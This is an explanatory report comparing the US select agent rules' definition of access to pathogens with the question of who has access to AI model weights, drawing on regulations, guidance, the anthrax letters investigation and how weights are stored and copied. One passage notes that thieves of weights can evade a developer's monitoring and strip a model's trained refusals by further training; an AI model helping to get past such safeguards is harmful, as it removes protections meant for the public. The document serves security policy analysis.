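# What counts as access to AI model weights, compared with access to dangerous pathogens

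## Select agents and model weights: the background

United States law restricts who may have access to certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents. A person has access if they possess a select agent or have the ability to gain possession of one, so a technician who holds the key to a freezer of select agents counts even if she has never opened it. Companies that build AI models face a similar problem with model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who gets a complete set has the model. Weights differ from vials because computers copy them from machine to machine, programs read them with nobody present, and customers use them over the internet without receiving them. The engineers who run the storage could often reach the weights even if they have never opened a file. It is therefore not obvious to AI developers who has access, whereas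 American regulators have applied their definition to laboratories for some twenty years.

### The Federal Select Agent Program

In the autumn of 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news offices and two senators, and five people died. Congress responded with the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002. According to *Division of Select Agents and Toxins*, a short history by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the Act led to a regulator with the power to decide who may possess, use and transfer select agents, and how and where. Under the statute, which FindLaw reproduces, a registered laboratory may give access only to people it judges to have a "legitimate need" to handle or use the agents, and it must send their names to the government, which checks each person. The scheme has therefore relied on a list of named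 individuals from the start.

Two departments run the Federal Select Agent Program, according to its website. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), through CDC, regulates agents that cause disease in humans, and the Department of Agriculture, through its Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), regulates those that threaten animals and plants. Both regulate agents that threaten people and livestock alike, such as the anthrax bacterium. According to the program's annual report, 230 organisations were registered at the end of 2024, of which 36 per cent were universities and colleges, 29 per cent were state or local government bodies and 17 per cent were companies. The total may have changed since, because a January 2025 revision of the list dropped the three *Brucella* bacteria, which had been the agents that laboratories most often registered with CDC.

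A laboratory needs a certificate of registration to possess, use or transfer a select agent, with some exemptions, such as the one for diagnostic samples. The regulation, eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins*, limits each certificate to one physical location (a room, a building or a group of buildings), specific agents and specific activities, for at most three years. An applicant submits the list of agents, the rooms, the planned work and the name of everyone who will have access, and inspectors then visit to verify all of it. After that, the laboratory must get approval before changing anything. The select agent program approved 960 amendments in 2024, 47 of which altered a room or suite.

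The rooms listed on the certificate are the registered space. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Plan Guidance*, a laboratory must register every area where it uses or stores select agents, including long-term storage, and close it to the public. This makes access easier to define, because an agent may lawfully be kept only in those rooms. The people who could take it are largely those who can enter them, and an inspector can count the entrances.

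One named person, the Responsible Official, is accountable for the laboratory's compliance. The Responsible Official must have authority to act for the organisation and must be physically present at the site, not just available by telephone or video. The official ensures that every registered space is inspected each year, and must notify CDC or APHIS immediately when the organisation ends someone's access.

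The government checks individuals through a security risk assessment. The FBI's Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group searches electronic records to find out whether the applicant is in a category that federal criminal law bars from select agents. HHS or the Department of Agriculture then refuses access or approves it for up to three years. In 2024 the FBI unit identified 18 people as barred, seven of them because they were in the country unlawfully, while the program granted 4,210 approvals. At the end of the year, 8,902 people held approvals. Some of them work at more than one site, so adding up the approved people at each organisation gives 9,225, an average of about 40 per organisation.

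A records search will not reveal a recent grievance or a gambling debt, and the rules go further for the most dangerous agents. CDC (2012) created a top category, Tier 1, after a presidential order called for one. It covers the agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and the greatest potential for mass casualties or devastating effects on the economy, critical infrastructure or public confidence. These include the Ebola and smallpox viruses and the anthrax bacterium. A laboratory with Tier 1 agents must assess each person's suitability before granting access and keep assessing it afterwards, partly through reports by colleagues. It must also have at least three security barriers between an intruder and the agents. At the end of 2024, 119 organisations were registered for Tier 1 agents, just over half of all registered organisations.

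These extra checks depend on whether a person can reach the agent itself. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* on security, people who can enter a shared laboratory but cannot open the locked Tier 1 freezer inside it do not need the suitability assessment.

### Model weights and where they sit

An AI model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output through a very long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. In a report on models whose weights anyone can download, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) describes weights as values that the model learns during training and that determine its behaviour. They are stored as ordinary files. Running the model also requires knowledge of its design and suitable hardware, but the weights are the part that is very expensive to produce.

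File size depends on how many weights the model has and how precisely the developer stores each one. Two bytes per weight is common. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, a downloadable model from 2024, has 405 billion weights and takes up about 810 gigabytes at that precision. A model with a trillion weights would take up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the number of weights in their leading models, so outsiders can only estimate the size of those files. Engineers often store weights at lower precision, a technique called quantisation. At half a byte per weight, the trillion-weight model shrinks to half a terabyte, with some loss of quality.

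Weights are first produced on a cluster, a group of connected machines that train or run models. A cluster might be several thousand servers in one data centre that spend three months training a single model. A model of this size doesn't fit on one chip, so each chip holds a shard, which is one part of the full set of weights. Hardware fails regularly in runs this long, so the training program saves a checkpoint at intervals, a copy of everything it needs to resume. Checkpoints are larger than the finished weights. Adam, a widely used training method, keeps two running averages for every weight, so if the program stores all three numbers at four bytes each, a checkpoint of a trillion-weight model takes up twelve terabytes. A long run can leave many checkpoints behind.

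Other jobs then each load a copy of a checkpoint from storage into memory. One trains the model further on examples of good answers, several test it, and another converts the final version into a compact format for use. Some of these jobs also write new copies to disk. Usually no person opens a file at any of these steps. The jobs run under service accounts, which are identities with their own credentials that belong to programs. For example, a nightly job might use a service account to copy new checkpoints from the training cluster to long-term storage.

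When the developer releases the model, deployment software sends the weight files to the machines that will serve it, often in several data centres. If the developer encrypts the files in storage, they must be decrypted before the chips can compute with them. A group of chips then holds the model in memory, with each chip storing part of it, and a popular model runs on many such groups at once.

Users reach a hosted model through an inference endpoint, a network address that accepts inputs and returns outputs. Customer-service software that sends a shopper's question to an endpoint and displays the reply uses the weights but never receives them. NTIA makes the same distinction, stating that people and software that use a model in this way "cannot directly access the weights themselves".

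Infrastructure administrators run the machines, storage, keys, accounts or buildings behind all of these systems. They work for the developer or for a cloud provider that rents computers to it. One example is a storage engineer who can change the permissions on the folder where a developer keeps its checkpoints. She may never have run an AI model and may not know what the folder contains.

### Why compare the two

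For both model weights and pathogens, the harm to prevent begins when the wrong person obtains them. Sella Nevo, who directs the Meselson Center at the research institute RAND, explained why in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He cited estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra, and compared them with a cost of less than half a cent for a large language model to process a thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). A thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. Thieves can also avoid the developer's endpoint monitoring by running the model on their own machines, and they can remove its trained refusals with further training. NTIA noted that developers cannot recall weights they have deliberately published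 once people have downloaded them, and the same is true of stolen weights.

The comparison with model weights applies to only part of what the select agent rules are for. Much of the program's daily work concerns accidents. In 2024, registered laboratories reported 273 releases, a category that includes any event that exposes a worker to an agent, along with nine losses and no thefts. Model weights cannot infect the people who handle them, so the relevant comparison is with the program's security rules, where nearly every duty depends on the meaning of "access". It determines who needs the FBI's check and who needs an escort. Wherever access is possible, a cleaner or repair worker without approval may enter only with an approved person continuously alongside. The laboratory must also record who enters and when. An AI developer likewise has to define access before it can settle whom to vet,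 whose actions to log and who may work only under supervision. Too narrow a definition may leave out the people who could most easily take a copy, while one that includes everyone who touches the systems may cover too many people to check carefully.

Nevo uses a simple calculation to show why the size of the group matters. Suppose the head of an AI company has 50 employees with full permission to read the weights and is 98 per cent confident in each of them. The chance that all 50 are trustworthy is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 per cent, which leaves nearly a two-thirds chance of a leak. An average select agent laboratory has a similar number of approved people, about 40. Yet if 2 per cent of approved people stole agents, the program's 8,902 would include nearly 180 thieves, and laboratories reported no thefts in 2024. A direct comparison is unsafe because Nevo attached no period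 of time to his figure, a laboratory might not notice that a trace of a culture was missing, and few buyers would pay as much for a plague sample as a rival company or state might pay for a leading model. Still, his 2 per cent seems to reflect an employer's uncertainty about 50 people more than a forecast of how many will steal. The calculation also treats each employee as an independent risk, which is roughly right for bribery but less so for a shared ideology. Neither objection undermines his main point that the risk grows with every person given access.

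Parts of the laboratory approach already appear in AI policy. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, written in 2023, modelled its AI Safety Levels loosely on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use to grade their containment. NTIA raised the possibility of giving weights to vetted researchers while withholding them from the public, which would be a form of person-by-person approval. Nevo's calculation suggests a test like the one Congress wrote into the 2002 Act, which limits access to people who need it. To act on any of these ideas, a developer or regulator has to know who can already get the weights, and four features of how developers handle them make that hard to establish.

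- **Copies:** a set of weights exists in many places at once, some of them holding only a shard or an encrypted file, and a definition has to settle which of these count as the thing possessed.
- **Programs:** software reads the weights under service accounts, so somebody has to decide whether the people who write, start or can alter that software have access too.
- **Endpoints:** a customer can put the model to work, for good or ill, without being able to carry the weights away.
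- **Administrators:** an engineer who has never opened a weight file, and has no reason to, may be able to give herself permission to copy it.

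## How the select agent rules define access

In the United States, HHS's version of the select agent rules defines access in section 73.10(b) of title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments*. As the text stood in August 2026, an individual "will be deemed to have access at any point in time" if that individual "has possession of a select agent or toxin" or has "the ability to gain possession" of one. Examples of possession include the "ability to carry, use, or manipulate" an agent or toxin. The definition applies to the ban in the preceding paragraph, which prohibits a registered laboratory from giving access to anyone the government has not approved after the FBI's check, and prohibits unapproved individuals from taking it.

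### The parts of the definition

The definition covers people who possess an agent and people who are able to gain possession of it. A researcher who pipettes a culture possesses the agent, and so does a colleague who carries a rack of tubes. The ability to gain possession does not depend on a person's intentions, their employer's permission or whether they have ever done it, so a technician who has never used their freezer key still counts. The definition therefore includes both potential access, which is what a person could reach whether or not they are allowed to, and authorised access, which is what the organisation has deliberately granted.

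The words "at any point in time" mean that access can begin and end. Someone who can reach an agent only on Tuesday mornings has access on Tuesday mornings, and the rule sets no minimum period. For example, in its published answers to laboratories' questions, CDC allows unapproved repair workers into a registered laboratory without an escort once the laboratory has moved the agents to another registered space and decontaminated the room. But cancelling a permission does not by itself end access. When a laboratory terminates someone's access, CDC expects the Responsible Official to make sure the person can no longer reach the agents, for instance by collecting keys, changing locks or disabling passwords.

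The definition applies only to individuals, so a machine cannot have access under it. The registration rules cover organisations instead. Excluding machines leaves out few cases in a laboratory, where a person nearly always has to open the freezer, but many more in a computer cluster, where software reads files with nobody present.

The government's list of approved people can include people who have no access to a select agent. According to CDC, the Responsible Official, the official's alternates and the individuals who own or control a private organisation must pass the FBI's check whether or not they can reach an agent.

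The sentence also does not specify how much effort counts. Read literally, it covers a burglar or anyone who could bribe a technician, since both have the ability to gain possession of a vial. No regulator reads it that way. The limits come from guidance, which mostly determines who has access.

### "Carries" and "ability to carry"

In FindLaw's copy of the text current in January 2025, the Agriculture Department's regulation on plant agents defines access in the same words as HHS's regulation, except that the examples of possession in parentheses are "carries, uses, or manipulates". The department adopted those words for both plant and animal agents in 2005.

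Under the Agriculture Department's wording, a person possesses an agent by doing something with it, while under HHS's wording, being able to do something with it is enough. By the Agriculture Department's examples, the technician with the unused key possesses nothing, but she could gain possession. By HHS's examples, she arguably possesses the vial already because she is able to carry it, and the words about gaining possession then add little. She has access on either reading and needs approval, so in a laboratory the choice of wording does not change who gets checked.

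The difference between the two departments' wording could matter where a duty depends on possession alone, as registration does, or where somebody can use a thing without holding it. Customers use AI models remotely every day, which nobody can do with an anthrax culture. In practice, HHS's wording has become the common one, and the Federal Select Agent Program repeats it in guidance for every registered laboratory. The difference looks accidental, since the two departments set out in 2005 to make their matching sections as similar as possible.

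### From the 2002 interim rule to the 2005 definition

The ability to gain possession was a later addition to the rules' definition of access. The government issued interim rules in December 2002, and they took effect in February 2003. In the preamble to its rule, *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2002), HHS said that nobody could have access without approval, but it did not explain what access was. HHS seems to have had mainly laboratory workers in mind when it estimated the costs. It expected 817 organisations to register and about 20,000 of their staff to need approval, or roughly 24 each. To illustrate, it gave average numbers of employees who directly handle agents, from 12 at companies to almost 40 at universities. Today registered organisations average about 40 approved people each. The broader definition may have contributed to the rise, but so may the departure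 of smaller laboratories from the scheme.

The interim regulation did not define access, so CDC used the word's ordinary meaning. In its *FAQ for Select Agent Regulation (42 CFR 73)*, which dates from the interim period and survives in an archived copy of October 2004, CDC gave that meaning as "the freedom or ability to obtain or make use of". The next sentence applied it to anyone, including visitors, who could "obtain and make use of" an agent. The change from "or" to "and" matters if taken literally. A porter who could pocket a vial but did not know how to grow its contents would have access under the first wording but not under the second. CDC probably did not intend the difference. It also accepted that, as a practical matter, a locked container or an escort can limit a person's access. Both ideas survive in today's guidance, and they show that CDC was already thinking in terms of ability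 before the regulation mentioned it.

APHIS received 36 written comments on its interim rule, according to the preamble to its final rule, *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (2005). Several were about the word "access", which laboratories found confusing. One commenter said the rule used it both for people authorised to handle agents and for people merely entering a room where agents are present. Another wanted to replace it with "handle or use" throughout, because many people enter a containment area without touching an agent. A third called the regulations conceptually flawed because they restricted access to the laboratory instead of the agent, so laboratories had to vet or escort many people who needed the room for other reasons. Several proposed defining access as the "ability to gain physical control of select agents and toxins".

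APHIS replied that it still believed people who handle or use agents must have approval, and that it agreed with the commenters that people able to gain possession of agents should need it too. It presented the change as a concession, but most of these commenters had wanted the rule to cover fewer people. The interim rule had required approval for people with a legitimate need to handle agents, and the new definition extended the requirement to everyone who could get hold of one. The commenters did gain something, because the definition covers access to the agent rather than to the room, so in principle a person can be in a registered laboratory without having access.

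APHIS did not make supervision a general substitute for the FBI's check. One commenter suggested that a person whose check had taken more than ten working days should be able to start work under an approved colleague's direct supervision, but APHIS made no change. Another argued that a precise definition of access would make the statute's provision for "limited" approval unnecessary. The commenter took limited approval to mean handling agents only under supervision. APHIS kept limited approval, which it would decide case by case, because Congress had provided for it.

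APHIS and CDC worked on the final rules together. The APHIS rule and HHS's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2005) both appeared on 18 March 2005 and took effect a month later. HHS has since amended section 73.10 twice, in 2012 and 2017, and the section still counts the ability to gain possession as access.

### How the program applies the definition to people

The program has worked out the meaning of "ability" mostly by answering questions from laboratories. Its answers are guidance, and HHS attaches a disclaimer that such documents lack the force of law. In several answers, the program only repeats the definition and tells the laboratory to decide whether the person has access. The more specific answers show what the program counts as access.

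A laboratory that only stored select agents and did no work with them asked CDC whether it needed approval for people with access to its freezers. CDC answered that it did, so a person can have access without thawing or culturing anything.

The FBI checks everyone with access to any select agent, while employers assess the suitability only of people with access to Tier 1 agents. The Federal Select Agent Program has ruled that a person who can enter the room but cannot open the freezer may skip the suitability assessment, but this ruling does not waive the FBI's check. In its guidance on security plans, the program expects people with access to a registered space to have approval. Similarly, CDC's answer about shared laboratories is that unapproved researchers who work on ordinary organisms in a room with select agents need an escort at all times, unless the laboratory adds a further lock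 or alarm or moves the agents elsewhere. A researcher who comes and goes freely in a room with a locked Tier 1 freezer will therefore normally have passed the FBI's check without undergoing the suitability assessment.

The last barrier can also change from hour to hour. The Federal Select Agent Program describes a suite where staff work on Tier 1 agents only at set times. While the agent is out on the bench, the last barrier may be the suite door, and everyone who can open that door has access and needs the suitability assessment. When the agent goes back into its freezer, the freezer lock becomes the last barrier, and only people who can open that lock have access.

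The rule that lets unapproved cleaners enter under continuous escort also covers visitors. The program describes the escort as "a physical barrier" between the visitor and the agent. Escorts may have no other duties while escorting, and they must know what to watch for and have the means and ability to stop the visitor from obtaining anything. Visitors may watch but not handle the agent. A visiting scientist may observe an experiment, and a new employee may look on while a researcher checks infected animals in their cages, but picking up a tube would be access even with the escort beside them. The program's own inspectors also need escorts.

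An escort alone can be enough for an ordinary unapproved visitor. People whom the law bars outright, such as those convicted of a serious crime, may sometimes enter too, but on stricter terms. The Responsible Official must assess the risk and approve the visit beforehand. The laboratory must secure or remove the agents, have an escort monitor the person continuously, and verify afterwards that nothing has moved.

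Then there is the unapproved cleaner who works without an escort. The program gives laboratories four options for cleaning, maintenance and repair staff:

1. Use only approved people.
2. Provide an approved escort.
3. Move the agents to another registered area.
4. If the person will be alone, add protection beyond the ordinary locked freezer, such as a second lock, a keypad lock or a tamper alarm connected to the building's intrusion detection system.

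The program does not explain why a locked freezer is not enough in the last case, but its other rules suggest two reasons. First, the regulations already require every freezer, refrigerator or cabinet that holds an agent to be secure against unauthorised access, so the lock adds nothing to the normal arrangements. The escort is the extra protection when an unapproved person comes in, and a laboratory that removes the escort has to replace it with something else. Second, according to the guidance on security plans, locks delay an intruder, but only a response force, such as guards or police, will stop one. A cleaner alone in the room is already past the doors, has a good reason to be there and may have an hour with the freezer. For Tier 1 agents, the requirement for an intrusion detection system even lapses while somebody occupies the room. A tamper alarm on the freezer restores the chance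 that someone will respond.

Someone who only watches the feed from a security camera needs no approval, provided they could never reach the agent. A camera cannot replace an escort, because it can record a theft but not prevent one. The operator of an autoclave, a machine that sterilises waste with pressurised steam, needs approval, and also the suitability assessment if the waste contains a Tier 1 agent. An approved person must keep the load secure until the machine reaches effective operating conditions. The duty ends then, presumably because there will soon be no live agent left to steal. People who care for an animal infected with a Tier 1 agent also need both approval and the assessment, but the rules no longer cover an animal once staff have injected it with a toxin.

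### Locks, keys and the people who can make them

The most precise guidance on the ability to gain possession is an appendix about locks in the program's security plan document. It covers people who hold a key and people who could obtain or make one. For some locks, whether a person counts as having access depends on whether the space is protected by an intrusion detection system, meaning sensors that raise an alarm and summon a response force.

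| Type of lock | Who needs approval | Who else needs it if there is no intrusion detection system |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical key | Everyone with access to the key, or to the key of the box that holds it | Holders of master keys and building-wide keys; the organisation's locksmiths, if they have or can make the key and can trace it to the door |
| Keypad or combination | Everyone who has the code or can get it | Everyone who can change the code |
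| Key card | Everyone whose card opens the door, including facility-wide cards | No one further |
| Card with PIN, or fingerprint and similar readers | No additional requirement | No additional requirement |
| Emergency key held by first responders | No requirement | No requirement |

A locksmith who has never entered the laboratory can therefore need an FBI check, because he could cut a key and knows which door it fits. He would not need one if he didn't know which door the key fit, since the rules count his knowledge as part of his ability to gain access.

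The program says alarms are not barriers, because they cannot by themselves keep anybody out, yet an alarm on the door is enough to exempt the locksmith from the check. Suppose staff open a door with key cards, but the door also has an old mechanical lock. Anyone who holds the mechanical key needs approval, unless using it would set off the same alarm as breaking the door down. In that case, the program treats the key holder much like a burglar, as somebody for the response force to deal with.

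The appendix requires approval for people who can change a keypad code but has no matching entry for people who can issue a new key card or enrol a new fingerprint in newer systems. It requires the computer network behind those systems to meet the information security rules, but otherwise leaves the question of who needs approval to the program's guidance on IT staff.

### IT staff and databases

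According to the program, a laboratory has to work out whether an IT worker's function will provide access to an agent. Anyone, "including IT personnel", who will have access, "direct or otherwise", needs an FBI check and must be listed on the laboratory's registration form. IT is one of the 14 roles that applicants can choose on the FBI's form, alongside janitorial, maintenance, security and shipping.

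The program does not define "direct or otherwise". The natural reading is that it covers an IT worker who never goes near the laboratory but could open a way in, for example by issuing herself a card for the registered room. The program does not give that example, but the reading fits its treatment of people who can change a keypad code. It also fits a warning in the security plan guidance that former employees who can still control locks, access systems or alarms are a vulnerability. A wider reading, in which anyone who maintains a laboratory's network has indirect access, would conflict with the program's other answers.

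Under the select agent rules, a person who uses a laboratory's database needs approval if it contains information that will allow them to get at an agent. A person does not need approval if their duties are limited to retrieving information and they will not be able to reach the agents. Both conditions have to hold, though people sometimes shorten this to a rule that read-only users are exempt. Someone who can only read the database still needs approval if it lists door codes that would let them into the room where the agents are kept.

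The program also declined to restrict access to the computers themselves. When a laboratory asked whether the main aim was to limit access to data about agents, or even to the IT infrastructure, the program replied that the aim was to keep unauthorised people away from the agents. In reply to a question that assumed the laboratory had protected its select agent data with encryption and access lists, it said that the regulations do not restrict who may use the IT systems. It let the laboratory decide whether a second person could hold the means to decrypt that data as a backup. Laboratories may even publish information about their agents, as long as it would not help an unauthorised person reach them, though the program encourages them to keep locations and quantities private.

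Other rules protect information systems without treating their users as people with access to select agents. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Information Systems Security Controls Guidance* (2017), the regulations require laboratories to isolate outside connections to any system that manages security for a registered space, or to admit only authorised users through them. Laboratories must also let each user see only the information and equipment their role requires. The guidance ends with an optional checklist that includes background checks for full-time and part-time IT staff, and a laboratory may tick "No" without breaching the regulations. An ordinary network administrator at a university with a plague laboratory may therefore have had no federal check.

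This exemption for people who read records depends on the records being separate from the pathogen. It cannot simply carry over to an engineer with permission to read a file of model weights, because the file contains the weights themselves.

### A test behind the answers

In most of these answers, a person has access if they can open every barrier between themselves and the agent without help, and generally does not otherwise. This test is an inference from the program's answers. No regulation or guidance document contains it, so a laboratory could not cite it to an inspector.

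The program defines a barrier as a physical structure designed to keep unauthorised people out. A locked door is a barrier, but the card reader that unlocks it is not. Trained people can also serve as barriers while they are present, because they can intervene or call for help. The test does not require barriers to be physical, so it can also be applied to a file permission or an encryption key in a computer system.

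Suppose the plague bacterium, a Tier 1 agent, is in a freezer with a keypad lock, and people need key cards to enter the building and the laboratory. A receptionist with only a building card has no access. An approved researcher has both cards but not the code, so she can't open the freezer and doesn't need the suitability assessment. A technician with both cards and the code can open everything and needs both checks. A facilities engineer has no laboratory card, but she runs the card system and can reset the keypad. She could open all three barriers without help, so she is in the same category as the technician under the test.

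The word "open" has to mean open without force. The program takes roughly that view when it decides which entrances to a registered space need alarms. An entrance counts if a person can generally get through it without breaking anything. Security plans deal with break-ins by delaying and responding to them. In an example from the security plan guidance, an intruder who breaks a window and forces the doors reaches the agent in ten minutes. With better security the same intruder needs fifteen minutes, and the police arrive in eight. These measures aren't meant to make theft impossible, and being able to break in doesn't mean a person needs an FBI check.

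The number of closed barriers required depends on the person. One locked freezer is enough to exempt an approved researcher from the suitability assessment, but not enough to leave an unapproved cleaner alone in the room. For a legally barred visitor, the agents must be secured and an escort must be present. The test identifies which barriers to look at, and the program requires more of them when it knows less about someone or when nobody is watching.

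Two of the program's rules do not fit the test. In an emergency, firefighters and other first responders may enter without approval or an escort if no escort is possible, and the laboratory accounts for its agents afterwards. The responders may well be able to take a vial, but the program accepts this because keeping them out would be worse. It controls emergency keys through logs and notification instead.

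In the second example, a laboratory asked whether someone without approval could accept a package containing a select agent. The program replied that it depends on the circumstances, and that a laboratory has not "received" the package until the intended recipient, who must have approval, takes possession of it. A mailroom clerk without approval can apparently sign for the box and carry it to a shelf, even though HHS's own examples of possession include the ability to carry an agent.

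How a laboratory must handle an arriving package seems to depend on its label. If the label identifies the contents only as hazardous material, the package can sit with other hazardous shipments. If it names a select agent, the laboratory has to secure the package, for instance in a cage or with approved staff, and must register any area that stores it, even temporarily. The label matters because a clerk who handles a package that doesn't name the agent does not know what she could take. Jurisdiction may also play a part, since HHS left the transport of agents to the Department of Transportation in 2002, and a newly arrived package has only just finished being transported.

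## Possession of things that can be copied

When somebody takes a package from a laboratory's shelf, the package is gone. When somebody copies a file of model weights, the original stays where it was and works as well as before. People who doubt that the select agent definition could apply to AI often start from this difference, and their argument has four steps:

1. A person can copy model weights perfectly without removing the original.
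2. Nobody can do that with a pathogen.
3. A definition built on possession works only for things that one person loses when another person takes them.
4. The select agent definition therefore cannot carry over to model weights.

The claim about weights is correct. An engineer can verify a copy by calculating its checksum, a short number that depends on every byte in the file, and comparing it with the original's. The claim about pathogens is wrong for most select agents, because bacteria and viruses multiply. The claim about possession is therefore also wrong, because since 2005 American regulators have applied a possession-based definition of access to organisms that copy themselves.

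### Why counting vials does not work

A National Research Council committee that reviewed the select agent rules concluded in *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) that counting vials gives laboratories a false sense of security. It noted that a person can start a new culture from a single microorganism and grow large volumes within hours or a day. Nobody could detect the loss of so little material, and the number of vials would stay the same.

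Unlike microbes, toxins don't replicate. If someone takes a milligram of ricin, the laboratory has a milligram less, so measuring the stock can reveal the theft. Under the record-keeping rule of the time, a laboratory had to record the current quantity of each toxin. For a stored microbe, it had to record the quantity it had received from others, where it kept the stock, and who had moved or used it. The committee wanted laboratories to keep measuring toxins but to stop counting vials of microbes, except when one site ships them to another.

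Instead, the committee recommended that each laboratory record which agents it has, where it keeps them, who has access and when, and what the work is for. The records would cover cultures in dishes and infected animals as well as frozen stocks. The committee drew the opposite conclusion from the copying argument, holding that laboratories should control access because microbes multiply and nobody can keep track of them by quantity.

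Microbes copy themselves less exactly than computers copy files, because mutations build up as a culture grows. But a thief who wants a deadly bacterium doesn't need an exact copy, so this difference does little to support the argument.

The committee also compared pathogens with nuclear materials. Nuclear plants can account for most of their material by measuring it, although some always goes missing in processing. Nuclear material is difficult and expensive to produce and often detectable from a distance, while pathogens are cheap to grow, undetectable from a distance and mostly present in nature. Model weights are expensive to produce, like nuclear material, and cheap to multiply, like microbes. Unlike most pathogens, they don't occur in nature. Someone who cannot get into a laboratory might still isolate some select agents from a sick animal, but apart from imitating a model through its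 outputs, the only way to get a developer's unpublished weights is from a copy that originated with the developer. Controlling access to existing copies therefore blocks more of the routes to weights than it does to many pathogens.

### Who had access to the anthrax flask

When the FBI investigated the 2001 anthrax letters, it made an unusually thorough attempt to list everyone with access to one batch of a pathogen. By 2007 investigators had traced the spores to a batch called RMR-1029. Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist, had created it in October 1997 and kept it in a flask at an Army research institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland. According to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), the mailer had grown the letter spores from material from this batch, so the flask never had to leave its cold room.

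Ivins logged the spores he gave to colleagues, but investigators found that he had not recorded 14 withdrawals made before the mailings. The log also did not account for about 220 millilitres, partly because of an arithmetic error. Even a complete and accurate log would not have revealed the theft of a drop.

To find out who could have taken a sample, investigators started with electronic records of who had entered the rooms. These went back only to August 1998, ten months after Ivins created the batch, so for the earlier months investigators read researchers' notebooks and publications and interviewed the researchers about their time in the laboratory. They then compared the names with the list of people whose vaccinations were up to date, because the institute required vaccination for entry. This gave them a list of everyone with what the Department of Justice called "theoretical access",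 which is close to what the select agent rules call the ability to gain possession.

The size of the list depended on the period and on which copies the investigators included. In September and October 2001, 14 people had access to the rooms that held the flask. Between the creation of the batch and the mailings, 131 people had access to them. Another 246 had access to similar rooms in a second building, where the batch was kept according to one early record, and where staff sometimes left samples overnight before experiments. Some people were on both lists. Ivins had also sent spores to a commercial laboratory in the Midwest, where 42 people entered the room that held them. *Secret Reports* (Gordon and Engelberg, 2011), a joint investigation by three American news organisations, put the total at as many as 419.

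Both 14 and 419 are reasonable counts of the people who had access. The investigators thought the mailer was probably among those with access that autumn, because the letters referred to the September 11 attacks and the second set of spores was purer than the first. But someone who had taken a sample in 1998 could have grown more from it in 2001. Under the select agent definition, access ends when a laboratory takes back the key, but a copy taken earlier still exists. Similarly, cancelling an engineer's permission to access model weights stops her from making new copies but doesn't remove any she already has, so a developer needs a record of past access as well as a current list.

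Investigators narrowed the list partly by skill. At the commercial laboratory, fewer than 20 of the 42 people could work with anthrax, and the rest were administrators, animal handlers, maintenance workers and quality inspectors. The select agent definition of access does not consider skill, so a maintenance worker who could take a tube has access whether or not he could grow its contents.

Not everyone accepted the FBI's account, and no court tested it because Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors charged him. Gordon and Engelberg obtained two security reports from 2002, one by Sandia National Laboratories and one by Army auditors. The Sandia team found that the institute's personnel database omitted 213 employees and still listed 80 who had left, and that a tube of Ivins's spores had sat for weeks in a refrigerator in a second building. The team also warned that a dishonest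 worker could hide a theft by growing more of the pathogen to replace what was stolen. A Justice Department spokesman replied that the FBI had looked at everyone whose key card opened the laboratories and investigated everyone with theoretical access. That answers the criticism only if card readers controlled access to every place the spores had been.

Scientists raised a separate doubt about the flask. The National Academies' *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) discussed the limits of using statistics to measure how strongly the genetic results tied the letters to RMR-1029, and a disputed sample that Ivins had submitted. The committee was not asked to judge other evidence, such as fingerprints, handwriting or behaviour. Its concerns still matter for the list of names, which is useful only if the flask was the source.

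### What still differs

To steal a vial, a thief or an accomplice must be in the same room as it at least once, but someone with the right credentials can copy model weights from another continent. People who can open every barrier without help may therefore include contractors who have never visited the developer's offices and can't be watched by an escort in the room. The nearest equivalent to an escort is a second person who approves each request. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an employee who needs the company's weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get someone else's authorisation, and the permission then expires. This may work better than watching a laboratory bench, where even a careful observer might miss the theft of a tiny amount, as the National Research Council noted.

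Copying weights is also faster than growing a pathogen and needs less skill. Anthrax spores typically take 12 to 18 hours to grow, and then someone has to harvest, wash and concentrate them. Drying them into a powder takes further equipment. An expert whom the FBI consulted could name only about 12 researchers who might have the skill and equipment to make spores as pure as those in the letters, though the Department of Justice acknowledged that his list was incomplete. Running stolen weights takes suitable chips, which cloud companies rent by the hour, and software that many thousands of engineers know how to use. A thief might need to adapt that software to an unpublished design, but this would narrow a list of suspects much less than the ability to make pure anthrax spores did.

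Weights also exist in many more places than a laboratory's cultures, but the number of copies matters less than the number of people who can access them. If ten engineers control every copy, ten people have access whether there is one copy or 500. More people gain access when another team or company takes charge of some of the machines that store the weights.

Weights are easier to protect in one respect, because a thief can grow more bacteria from a single one but needs nearly all of a model's weights, which take time to move. Nobody could recover the rest of a weight file from a tenth of it, so some people who hold part of a model have nothing they can use.

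### What gives a person a usable copy

Stolen weights are dangerous because a thief can run them without the developer's monitoring and safeguards. The closest equivalent of a vial of viable pathogen is therefore a complete, decrypted copy of the weights that a person can run on machines they control.

| What the person has | Usable copy? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, decrypted file | Yes | Nothing important |
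| Compressed or fine-tuned version | Yes | Sometimes a little quality |
| One shard | No | The other shards |
| Weights in chip memory | Yes, if the person can read the memory of every chip in the set | Otherwise, a way to read them out |
| Encrypted file | No | The key |
| Key | No | The file |

To run a model, a person needs its weights, a description of its design, and the table that converts text into numbers. The last two are tiny compared with the weights, and developers often keep all three in the same folder. An engineer can also work out much of the design from the names and dimensions of the arrays in the weight file. Someone who has the weight file but no suitable chips should still count as having access, just as the select agent rules count people who can reach a pathogen but could not grow it.

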